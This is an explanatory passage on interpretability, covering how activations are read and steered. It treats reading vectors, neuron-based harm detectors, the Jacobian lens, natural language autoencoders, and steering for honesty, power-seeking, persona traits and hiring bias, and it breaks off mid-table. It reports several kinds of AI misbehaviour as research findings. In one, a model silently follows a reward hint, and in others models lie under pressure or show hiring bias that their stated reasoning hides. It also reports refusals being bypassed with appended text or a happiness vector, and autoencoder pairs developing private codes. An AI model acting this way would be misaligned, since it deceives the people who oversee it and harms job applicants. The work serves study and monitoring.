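The best-known early evidence that a concept can be read from activations came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat on a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, and compared three ways of getting an answer from each model.

Standard scoring picks the option that the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. A second method asks the model to rate each option's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The researchers converted the steps to numbers between −1 and 1 and averaged them, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The third method, reading, scores each option by the dot product of its activations with a truthfulness vector.

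They built that vector from three sources: 50 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, five question-and-answer examples written by the 13-billion-parameter model, and the six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, with a false answer added to each. The table gives the percentage of questions each method got right.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Average |
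|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Model's own rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| Reading, science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| Reading, generated examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| Reading, sample questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

These figures come from reading alone, whereas the 18.1-point improvement mentioned earlier came from changing the activations.

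Reading activations beat standard scoring by 24 to 28 points on average. Standard scoring is a weak baseline because it picks the answer that is the most likely text, and popular misconceptions are likely text. Asking the model to rate the answers is a fairer comparison, and it needs no access to activations. The average advantage over these ratings was 10 to 14 points, most of which came from the smallest model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the vector from science questions did slightly worse than the model's own ratings.

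The more impressive findings are that a vector from science questions worked on popular misconceptions at all, and that three quite different sources gave similar results. This suggests that the models represented something like truthfulness in a form that carried over across different kinds of questions. Zou and colleagues also attributed most of the low standard scores to models knowingly giving false answers, a separate claim that needs different evidence.

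"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" compares reading with few-shot prompting, in which the model sees some solved examples before answering, on five ordinary question-answering benchmarks. Reading used no more examples than the prompts. Averaged across models, it scored about 11 points higher on both RACE, a reading-comprehension test, and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On CommonsenseQA the average gain was under one point, and the largest model scored 75.1% with reading and 78.5% with few-shot prompting.

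### How the template, token and layer change the result

Anyone who repeats the procedure has to make several choices, and some of them, most clearly the choice of layer, affect the score as much as the choice between reading activations and asking the model. For the figures in the table, Zou and colleagues chose layers with a small validation set. They also reported results for each model's best layer, but finding that layer requires checking every layer against the test answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model and the vector from sample questions, accuracy was 54.2% with the layer chosen by validation and 64.2% with the best layer. An operator has no test answers for new traffic, so the lower number is the better guide to real use.

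The useful layers also differ between models, so a layer that works for one version of a model may be a poor choice for another. Reading worked at nearly all middle and late layers of the 7-billion-parameter chat model, but accuracy often declined in the later layers of the base model, the version before Meta trained it to chat.

The choice of token matters most when the prompt is misleading. The researchers added a remark in which the user makes a randomly chosen guess at how truthful the answer is. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA from 49.7% to 37.8% when they read the last token of the template, but only from 56.8% to 56.2% when they read the token "truth". Perhaps the last token's activation already reflects the answer the model is about to give, which the user's remark influences. But the pattern did not hold for the largest model, where accuracy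 fell by 6 points at the last token, by about the same at "truth", and by 12 points at "ness", the final part of "truthfulness". No token was safest for every model, so someone who wants a robust reading has to test for it.

There is less direct evidence about how much the template matters. Zou and colleagues wrote a different one for each task, asking about truthfulness for TruthfulQA, correctness for OpenBookQA and plausibility for CommonsenseQA. This is sensible, but it also lets researchers adjust the wording until a benchmark score looks good. The dashboard described earlier gives some idea of the template's effect, since its probes were only slightly more accurate with an added sentence about the trait.

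Results also vary by chance, and on the ordinary benchmarks a small fraction of runs did much worse than average. The researchers attribute this to random samples of stimuli that share a superficial feature, which PCA then picks up instead of the concept. The direction (1, −1) in the two-dimensional example is a failure of this kind. With so few examples, it is safer to draw several samples and compare the resulting vectors before relying on one.

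### Single neurons as detectors

A model also contains ready-made detectors, which it acquired in training. The feed-forward part of each layer consists of thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, then adds that number times a fixed output vector back to the stream. In many current models the number is

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

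where $x$ is the rescaled residual stream and $g$ and $u$ are directions the model has learned. SiLU is a function that is close to zero when its input is strongly negative and close to the input itself when that is large and positive. It works as a gate: unless $x$ points along $g$, the neuron stays nearly silent whatever its dot product with $u$.

Unlike the entries of the residual stream, neurons can't be rotated into one another without changing the model's behaviour, because the gate acts on each neuron separately. So there is more reason to hope that an individual neuron has a meaning, and to use its activation as a score without training.

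The evidence for this hope used to be mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes probes limited to a few neurons at a time. One neuron they found responded specifically to French text, while another responded to six unrelated phrases. Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study and turned to directions or to learned dictionaries of features.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages on which each neuron fired most strongly, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what the neuron's output vector contributes. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar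 passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore probably still the better choice when labelled examples exist, but neurons are more attractive for new kinds of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the two researchers also revisited the objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is coherent, but using it to detect hacking would cause false alarms on text about the Gospel. The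 1% figure covers only what neurons add, and a detector depends on what makes them fire, so the figure is less reassuring for monitoring than for understanding what a neuron does.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied firing more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. AI agents ran experiments on its neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Strong activations mattered most, since removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. An operator who uses a neuron as a detector can therefore reasonably set the threshold high enough to ignore weak firing.

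The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, which is an easy test. A monitor for poisoning has to distinguish instructions for making a poison from a news report about a poisoning, and both would look very different from random text. The test also measures how well the description predicts the neuron's activity, but evaluating a monitor requires measuring how many of the passages that contain the concept make the neuron fire. A neuron accurately described as "names of toxic chemicals" could still miss every set of instructions that uses code words.

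## Translating activations into text

Several methods from 2026 produce text about an activation without anyone choosing a concept in advance. By contrast, an investigator who has only a direction for deception will not find out that a model is working out a rhyme or has guessed that the user is a nurse.

### The Jacobian lens

The simplest output is a list of words. In its last step, a transformer multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. It works fairly well in late layers but badly in early ones, where the model represents information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, which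 corrects for this difference.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each entry of the final activation would change if someone nudged each entry of the activation at layer $l$. On a single prompt, these sensitivities depend on what the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers take an average:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

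The average covers every position $t$ at which the nudge could occur, every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble training text. Later positions matter because models often represent a word long before they could use it. After "Michael Jordan", a model may represent basketball even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

To read an activation $h$, one computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h))$ and sorts the tokens by score. The top tokens are those that $h$ would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, at the current position or a later one. The lens in effect supplies a ready-made direction for every token in the vocabulary.

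In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the top token across a range of layers was "orange". In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and "Soccer" ranked high just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

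The word list covers only a small part of the activation. The researchers split vectors for various concepts into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The lens seems good at finding what a model could report, but an empty list is weak evidence that nothing else is going on.

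The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token, and its early-layer readings are mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, predicts both misses and false positives. One commenter there tested whether the lens could detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that only counts words, and the gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

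In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions contribute very noisy sensitivities to the average, so the J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out junk tokens and borrows a change to the calculation from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, that change made "Japan" appear at layer 2 instead of layer 14. The J++ lens still has one matrix per layer. In preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor.

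### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate. The words "test", "user" and "lie" could come from a model that thinks the user is lying or from one that suspects its own honesty is being tested. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce sentences instead. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In this case, the input is an activation and the code is English text.

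Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for general readers, explains that the researchers instead count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Two models do the work, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that $h$ came from, sees only $z$ and produces a vector $R(z)$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

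$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because one can't differentiate through its choice of words. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, $1 - L/V$, where $L$ is the reconstruction error and $V$ is the error from always guessing the average activation.

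This objective does not require $z$ to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a model reading each text would be thinking about. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries. The fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

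The method requires a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation's description is then about 500 tokens long, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated the descriptions on five tasks where they could anticipate what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on text classification. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The scores can therefore show that training improves the descriptions, but not that reading them is better than reading the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods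 Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) had already found this weakness in tests of earlier methods.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a harder test for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked the model to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. With nearly all of the 32 prompt wordings, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently held information that it couldn't state when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 inferred these attributes from the text far better than Qwen did, so the same test would reveal little about a model that strong.

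There is also evidence that a verbaliser does more than recover the nearby text and elaborate on it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. On identical text, the same verbaliser gave a different answer for each copy, so the differences can't have come from the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of similar fine-tuned copies. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most copies.

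An investigator with a specific question could use an activation oracle, a model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. The question can also suggest an answer. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle may give a plausible guess, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence.

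### Invented details

The descriptions contain many invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave three wrong names as the real one, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. But it was right that the text was revealing someone's real name, and two of the surnames look like garbled versions of "Grizzell".

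Lek and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the source text did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. These figures include claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, as well as those it contradicts, so the share of false claims may be lower. Even so, readers should not assume that any single sentence in such a description is true.

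More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

The themes of these descriptions are more reliable than the details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens, and they give such claims more weight. This is sensible, but the repetitions aren't independent evidence, because neighbouring activations can be similar and the verbaliser may make the same mistake on each.

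### Why good reconstruction allows false claims

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to the training objective because a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that its claims about the activation are true. Similarly, a witness who describes a suspect as the tall doctor by the door may lead the police to the right person, even if the suspect is a baker in a white coat.

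Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much reconstruction depends on individual claims. He took 1,517 specific claims from an autoencoder's descriptions, changed each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of the claims, though the true share is probably higher because the test was not very sensitive. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the gist of a description.

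False wording can help the two models reconstruct an activation. In a synthetic setting where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, all five pairs under standard training developed private codes, which are false phrases from which the reconstructor had learned to recover the right vector. When he substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output, the codes mostly stopped working, while true claims still helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, where paraphrasing, reordering or translating a description into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. However, descriptions without hidden codes can still contain many mistakes.

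Researchers have tried changing what training rewards. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase that used a language model to reward claims the source text confirmed and penalise those it refuted, which substantially improved accuracy. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues instead rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, which slowed the growth of unsupported claims without using the source text.

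Rewards based on the source text make an autoencoder more reliable on claims that anyone could check by reading the text. It may still be unreliable on claims about what the model was thinking, which are mostly what an investigator wants.

### Examples that a forward pass can check

One response is to generate something that makes no claims at all. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write passages that strongly activate a given direction. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel. Its score for a passage $x$ and a direction $v$ is

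$$s(v,x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the activation of the model under study at token $t$ of the passage, and the cosine is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. Anyone with the weights can run the passage through that model and check the score. No second trained model has to interpret the text, so there is no partner with which to develop a private code.

Researchers usually find such passages by searching a large collection of text, but the collection may not contain a good one. On activations from Qwen3.6-27B, the best passage in 10 million tokens averaged a cosine similarity of 0.60, after the researchers subtracted what all activations have in common. A single generated passage averaged 0.80, and the best of 64 averaged 0.87. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder reached 0.64 to 0.74, although the autoencoder was not trained for this purpose.

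The researchers then compared how well each method revealed a known concept. The first two columns below show the percentage of cases in which a language model, given the output, correctly picked a steering vector's concept from ten options. The other columns show the percentage in which the output contained the target word.

| Method | Text concepts | Persona traits | Theme a passage only implies | Unstated step in a factual question |
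|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated examples | 95.8 | 83.7 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8 | 85.7 | 48.0 | 81.5 |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 85.3 | 71.4 | 10.8 | 20.7 |
| Corpus search | 61.4 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 31.5 |

Generated examples did as well as the autoencoder on steering vectors, using about a quarter as much text. The autoencoder was better at identifying what the model had inferred, so a tool that tends to fabricate content can also find more. This comparison somewhat disadvantages the lens, since combining eight layers raised its last figure to 41.3%.

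A forward pass confirms that a passage activates the direction, but the reader still has to guess which aspect of the passage is responsible. Guessing is harder because the generated passages resemble one another. When a language model used them to write descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, the descriptions covered only 38% of the new passages that activated a given feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus examples. For 6.5% of features, all 64 attempts to generate an activating passage failed.

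### Checking claims about a model's reasoning

An investigator can test a description's claim about the model's reasoning by editing the description and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions did mention it, so the researchers replaced "rewarded" with "penalised", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

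They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the represented state influenced the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a simple disposition to produce certain outputs, could respond in the same way. The experiment also tests only the phrase that changed, so the rest of the description could be invented.

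Bazzani and Mossing devised a test in which the correct explanation is known. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed that mark and asked again to see whether the mark had influenced it. A language model then had to judge this from a description of the activation at the mark. Its accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of their changes to the method helped. One possible reason is that the activation contains little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, a better verbaliser could not supply it, and an investigator would have to rerun the model without the mark.

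## Steering a model by changing its activations

An investigator can learn how a mark in a prompt affects a model's answer by removing the mark and rerunning the model. Steering is a similar experiment inside the model. The investigator keeps the prompt the same but changes an activation, and the new answer indicates what the model would have done if it had represented something else. How much this reveals depends on the kind of change and on where the steering vector came from.

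### Ways to change an activation

Zou and colleagues used three operations: adding a vector to the activation, amplifying the activation's existing component along that vector, and removing that component. A fourth operation sets the score along the vector's direction to a chosen value. In the table, $v = (2, 0)$, $u$ is $v$ scaled to length one, and the chosen value is $b = 2$.

| Operation | Formula | Result for (1, 1) | Result for (−1, 1) |
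|---|---|---|---|
| Add | $a' = a + v$ | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Amplify | $a' = a + \mathrm{sign}(a \cdot v)\,v$ | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Project out | $a' = a - \frac{a \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Set to a value | $a' = a - (a \cdot u - b)\,u$ | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Adding $v = (2, 0)$ to the activation $a = (1, 1)$ gives $(3, 1)$. Projecting $v$ out of $a$ subtracts half of $v$, because $(a \cdot v)/(v \cdot v) = 2/4$, and leaves $(0, 1)$.

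Addition pushes every activation in the same direction, whereas amplification pushes each one further in the direction it already leans. Zou and colleagues tried both with a vector for harmfulness, to make Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, refuse harmful requests more reliably. When they appended nonsense text to the requests to get past the model's refusals, it refused 16% of harmful requests without steering, 81% with addition and 83% with amplification. Without that text, it answered 94% of harmless requests unsteered, 86% with addition and 88% with amplification. Amplification did slightly better on both measures, but it still made the model refuse more harmless requests than it did without steering.

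Projecting out a direction sets every activation's score along it to 0, which can be a value the model never produces on its own. For example, if one group's activations average 9 along the direction and another group's average 7, a score of 0 is far from both, while the midpoint, 8, lies between them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, encountered this problem with directions for race and gender. Setting the scores to 0 worked for two open models but left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so the researchers set the scores to the midpoint instead.

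Researchers usually multiply the vector by a coefficient, but the coefficient's size means little unless the reader knows the model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) studied steering against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It used vectors of length one, with a coefficient of 2,000 for a Gemma model and 200 for a Qwen model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) make strengths easier to compare across models by expressing them as a fraction $c$ of the average length $\mu$ of activations at the layer. The steered activation is then $a' = a + c\,\mu\,u$, where $a$ is the original activation and $u$ is the vector scaled to length one.

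One can also choose which tokens to steer. In the studies that Wehner and colleagues reviewed, steering only the first generated token had an effect that faded as the text continued, while steering every token worked better but harmed the writing more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steers only tokens whose score falls below a threshold, which is taken from a classifier that separates honest from dishonest responses. One of its two methods moves the scores of these tokens to a value typical of honest responses. With a threshold of 2 and a target of 3, (1, 1) becomes (3, 1). The point (4, 1) stays as it is, whereas adding $v$ would have moved it to (6, 1). The other method reflects the score across the threshold, so tokens just below it barely move.

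### Where the vector comes from

A reading vector is the source that needs the least compute. It takes a few dozen example pairs to build and one addition per steered layer to apply. Its weakness is that it pushes the activations in the same direction for every input.

The software computes a contrast vector for each input by running the input with two opposite instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracting one activation from the other. Steering an early layer changes what later layers receive, which can weaken the effect of vectors computed in advance. Zou and colleagues therefore steer the earliest chosen layer before computing the vector for the next, and repeat this for each later one. This procedure takes more than three times the usual computation for every request.

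Researchers can also learn a vector by gradient descent, which adjusts it in small steps to improve a measured result. In BiPO, a method that Wehner and colleagues describe, researchers collect pairs of desired and undesired outputs, then train the vector so that adding it makes the desired outputs more likely and subtracting it does the opposite. The trained vector takes no more computation to use than a reading vector. In the two independent comparisons that Wehner and colleagues found, a reading-based method was better at steering sentiment, and methods that learn the vector were better at steering towards concrete topics. The drawback for transparency is that training selects a learned vector for its effect on outputs, so it may not correspond to anything the model represents when it isn't being steered.

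The fourth option changes the weights. Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which Zou and colleagues introduced, trains small additions to the model until it produces steered activations by itself. For each training text $x$, they compute the original model's activation $a_l(x)$ and a contrast vector $v_l(x)$ at several layers $l$. They then minimise the distance between the adapted model's activation $\hat a_l(x)$ and the steered target:

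$$L = \sum_l \lVert \hat a_l(x) - (a_l(x) + \alpha\,v_l(x)) \rVert$$

"Low-rank" means that each addition is the product of two thin matrices. A weight matrix with 5,000 rows and columns has 25 million entries, but a rank-8 change to it needs only 80,000 numbers. For honesty, the researchers used rank 8, $\alpha = 5$ and 40 to 80 training steps on ordinary instructions. They could then merge the additions into the weights, so the model ran at its usual speed. However, training fixes the strength in advance, which gives the operator less flexibility.

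| Source | Preparation | Extra work per request | TruthfulQA accuracy, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | None | None | 35.9% |
| Reading vector | Record activations on example pairs | One addition per steered layer | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector | Write two opposite instructions | More than three times the usual computation in total | 54.0% |
| Gradient descent | Collect pairs of outputs and train a vector | One addition per steered layer | Not tested |
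| LoRRA | Short training run | Almost none | 47.5% |

All of these methods also require a search for a good layer and strength. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 30 combinations for each trait. On one high-end processor, the search took about 10 hours per trait for one small open model and 13 for another.

### Honesty and power-seeking

The accuracy figures in the table are from 2023 and concern LLaMA-2-Chat with 13 billion parameters. The 18.1-point improvement mentioned above is the gap between no steering and contrast vectors. Zou and colleagues took their reading vectors and LoRRA training texts from general instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA, so the model had not seen similar questions. They report that asking the model in the prompt to be more truthful did not help, but that adding the difference such an instruction made to its activations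 helped a great deal. With contrast vectors, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as those the best reading vector identified from its activations, which were correct 54.2% of the time.

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a more honest model from one that is more careful about facts. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which compares what models say under pressure with what they otherwise state as true, retested LoRRA and found that it reduced lying without eliminating it. Newer methods have produced better results. Herbster and colleagues built an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. On Llama-3.3-70B, their two threshold methods raised the MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%. When they steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which some players must deceive the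 rest, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% and 80%. The more effective method reduced this model's general abilities because many harmless tokens also fell below the threshold.

Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to change how models act in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that scores a player's choices for power-seeking and immorality as well as success. The table gives averages over 30 games.

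| Model | Steering | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Towards power and immorality | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Away from them | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Towards power and immorality | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Away from them | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering away from power and immorality lowered both scores by 4 to 7 points and barely reduced reward. Steering the larger model toward them had very little effect. The training instructions were to play a "power-seeking and immoral" character or the opposite, so the experiment can't show whether the model represents the two traits separately.

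### Character traits

Steering is most useful for transparency when it reveals a dependence that nobody would find by reading transcripts, such as the effect of something like mood on whether a model refuses harmful requests. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B refused 500 out of 500 harmful requests. It still refused them all when Zou and colleagues added a vector for sadness to its activations, but it complied with every one when they added a vector for happiness.

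Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, make such experiments easier to set up for character traits. The user describes a trait, and an automated procedure finds a direction for it. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' version, a model answers 20 questions, both under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, with five phrasings of each instruction. For evil, one instruction in *Steering at the Source* (2026) is to be malicious, and its counterpart is to give ethical, helpful answers. A typical question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail on either. They average the activations over each remaining answer, and the direction is the difference between the means of the two groups of answers.

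According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original study found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination that predicted how a model's personality would shift after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Steering with these vectors could control the shift. A developer could use them to check whether training a model on faulty code, for example, has also changed its personality.

Zeng and colleagues tested steering on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scored at least 70 for it and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10. All nine traits related to work as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering had some of its largest effects on hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Part of this pattern arises because a trait that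 starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points. A quick check of unsteered behaviour gave the same label for 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in the other, so black-box tests could have produced most of the labels. The study did not compare its steering vectors with random ones, so it is unclear how much of each effect was specific to the trait.

Their experiment on evil shows the benefit of steering more clearly. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers, so the usual procedure had no examples to use. The researchers took a vector from a version fine-tuned to be less restrained and added it to the original model. The average evil score reached 61.6 at the best setting, though individual answers varied widely. When the steered model still refused, its written reasoning often moved towards harmful content and then away from it. Ordinary prompting would have produced only refusals, but steering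 showed that the model could still produce the behaviour and that part of its resistance came from its reasoning.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that such directions appear early in pretraining, the long first stage of training. In OLMo-3-7B, vectors taken just 0.22% of the way through pretraining could steer the finished chat model. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Evidently, quite different vectors can push a model towards the same trait, so a vector that works doesn't have to closely match the model's own representation.

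### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks used steering to study bias in hiring decisions. They asked models to screen 111 real CVs for interviews, and changed the names to signal race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With little other context, the four open models they tested invited Black and White candidates at nearly the same rate. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

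The models' explanations gave no sign of this. In one scenario, changing the demographic signal flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To neutralise the bias in the open models, the researchers computed directions for race and gender from the difference in mean activations between groups on a separate set of synthetic scenarios. They rescaled each entry by how much it usually varies. While the model screened the CVs, they set its activations along both directions to the midpoint between the groups, at every layer and token. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

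Swapping names is enough to reveal such a bias, but steering adds evidence about its cause. In another test, the researchers anonymised the CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, which might reflect race or another difference between the colleges, such as prestige. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had derived from examples unrelated to colleges, removed most of the gap. Race is therefore the more likely explanation, unless the direction also captures something else that distinguishes the colleges.

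Even in settings with little bias, the intervention changed the average acceptance rate by up to 1.8 points, so it must flip some decisions for reasons unrelated to bias. A rejected applicant whose result changes under steering therefore can't be sure they were rejected because of race.

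## When a direction can be said to stand for a concept

The effect of neutralising a race direction is evidence about race only if the direction stands for race. Researchers usually defend this kind of claim in three steps. They argue that the direction predicts whether the concept is present, that adding it changes behaviour as the concept would suggest, and that it is therefore the model's representation of the concept. Each step can fail. A direction can predict a concept through something that accompanies it, adding the direction can change behaviour through an unexpected mechanism, and many other directions might have done the same.

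### Four tests

Zou and colleagues recommend four kinds of experiment, and trust a direction more when several of them agree.

| Test | What the researcher does | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Uses the direction to classify new examples | Activations along the direction vary with the concept |
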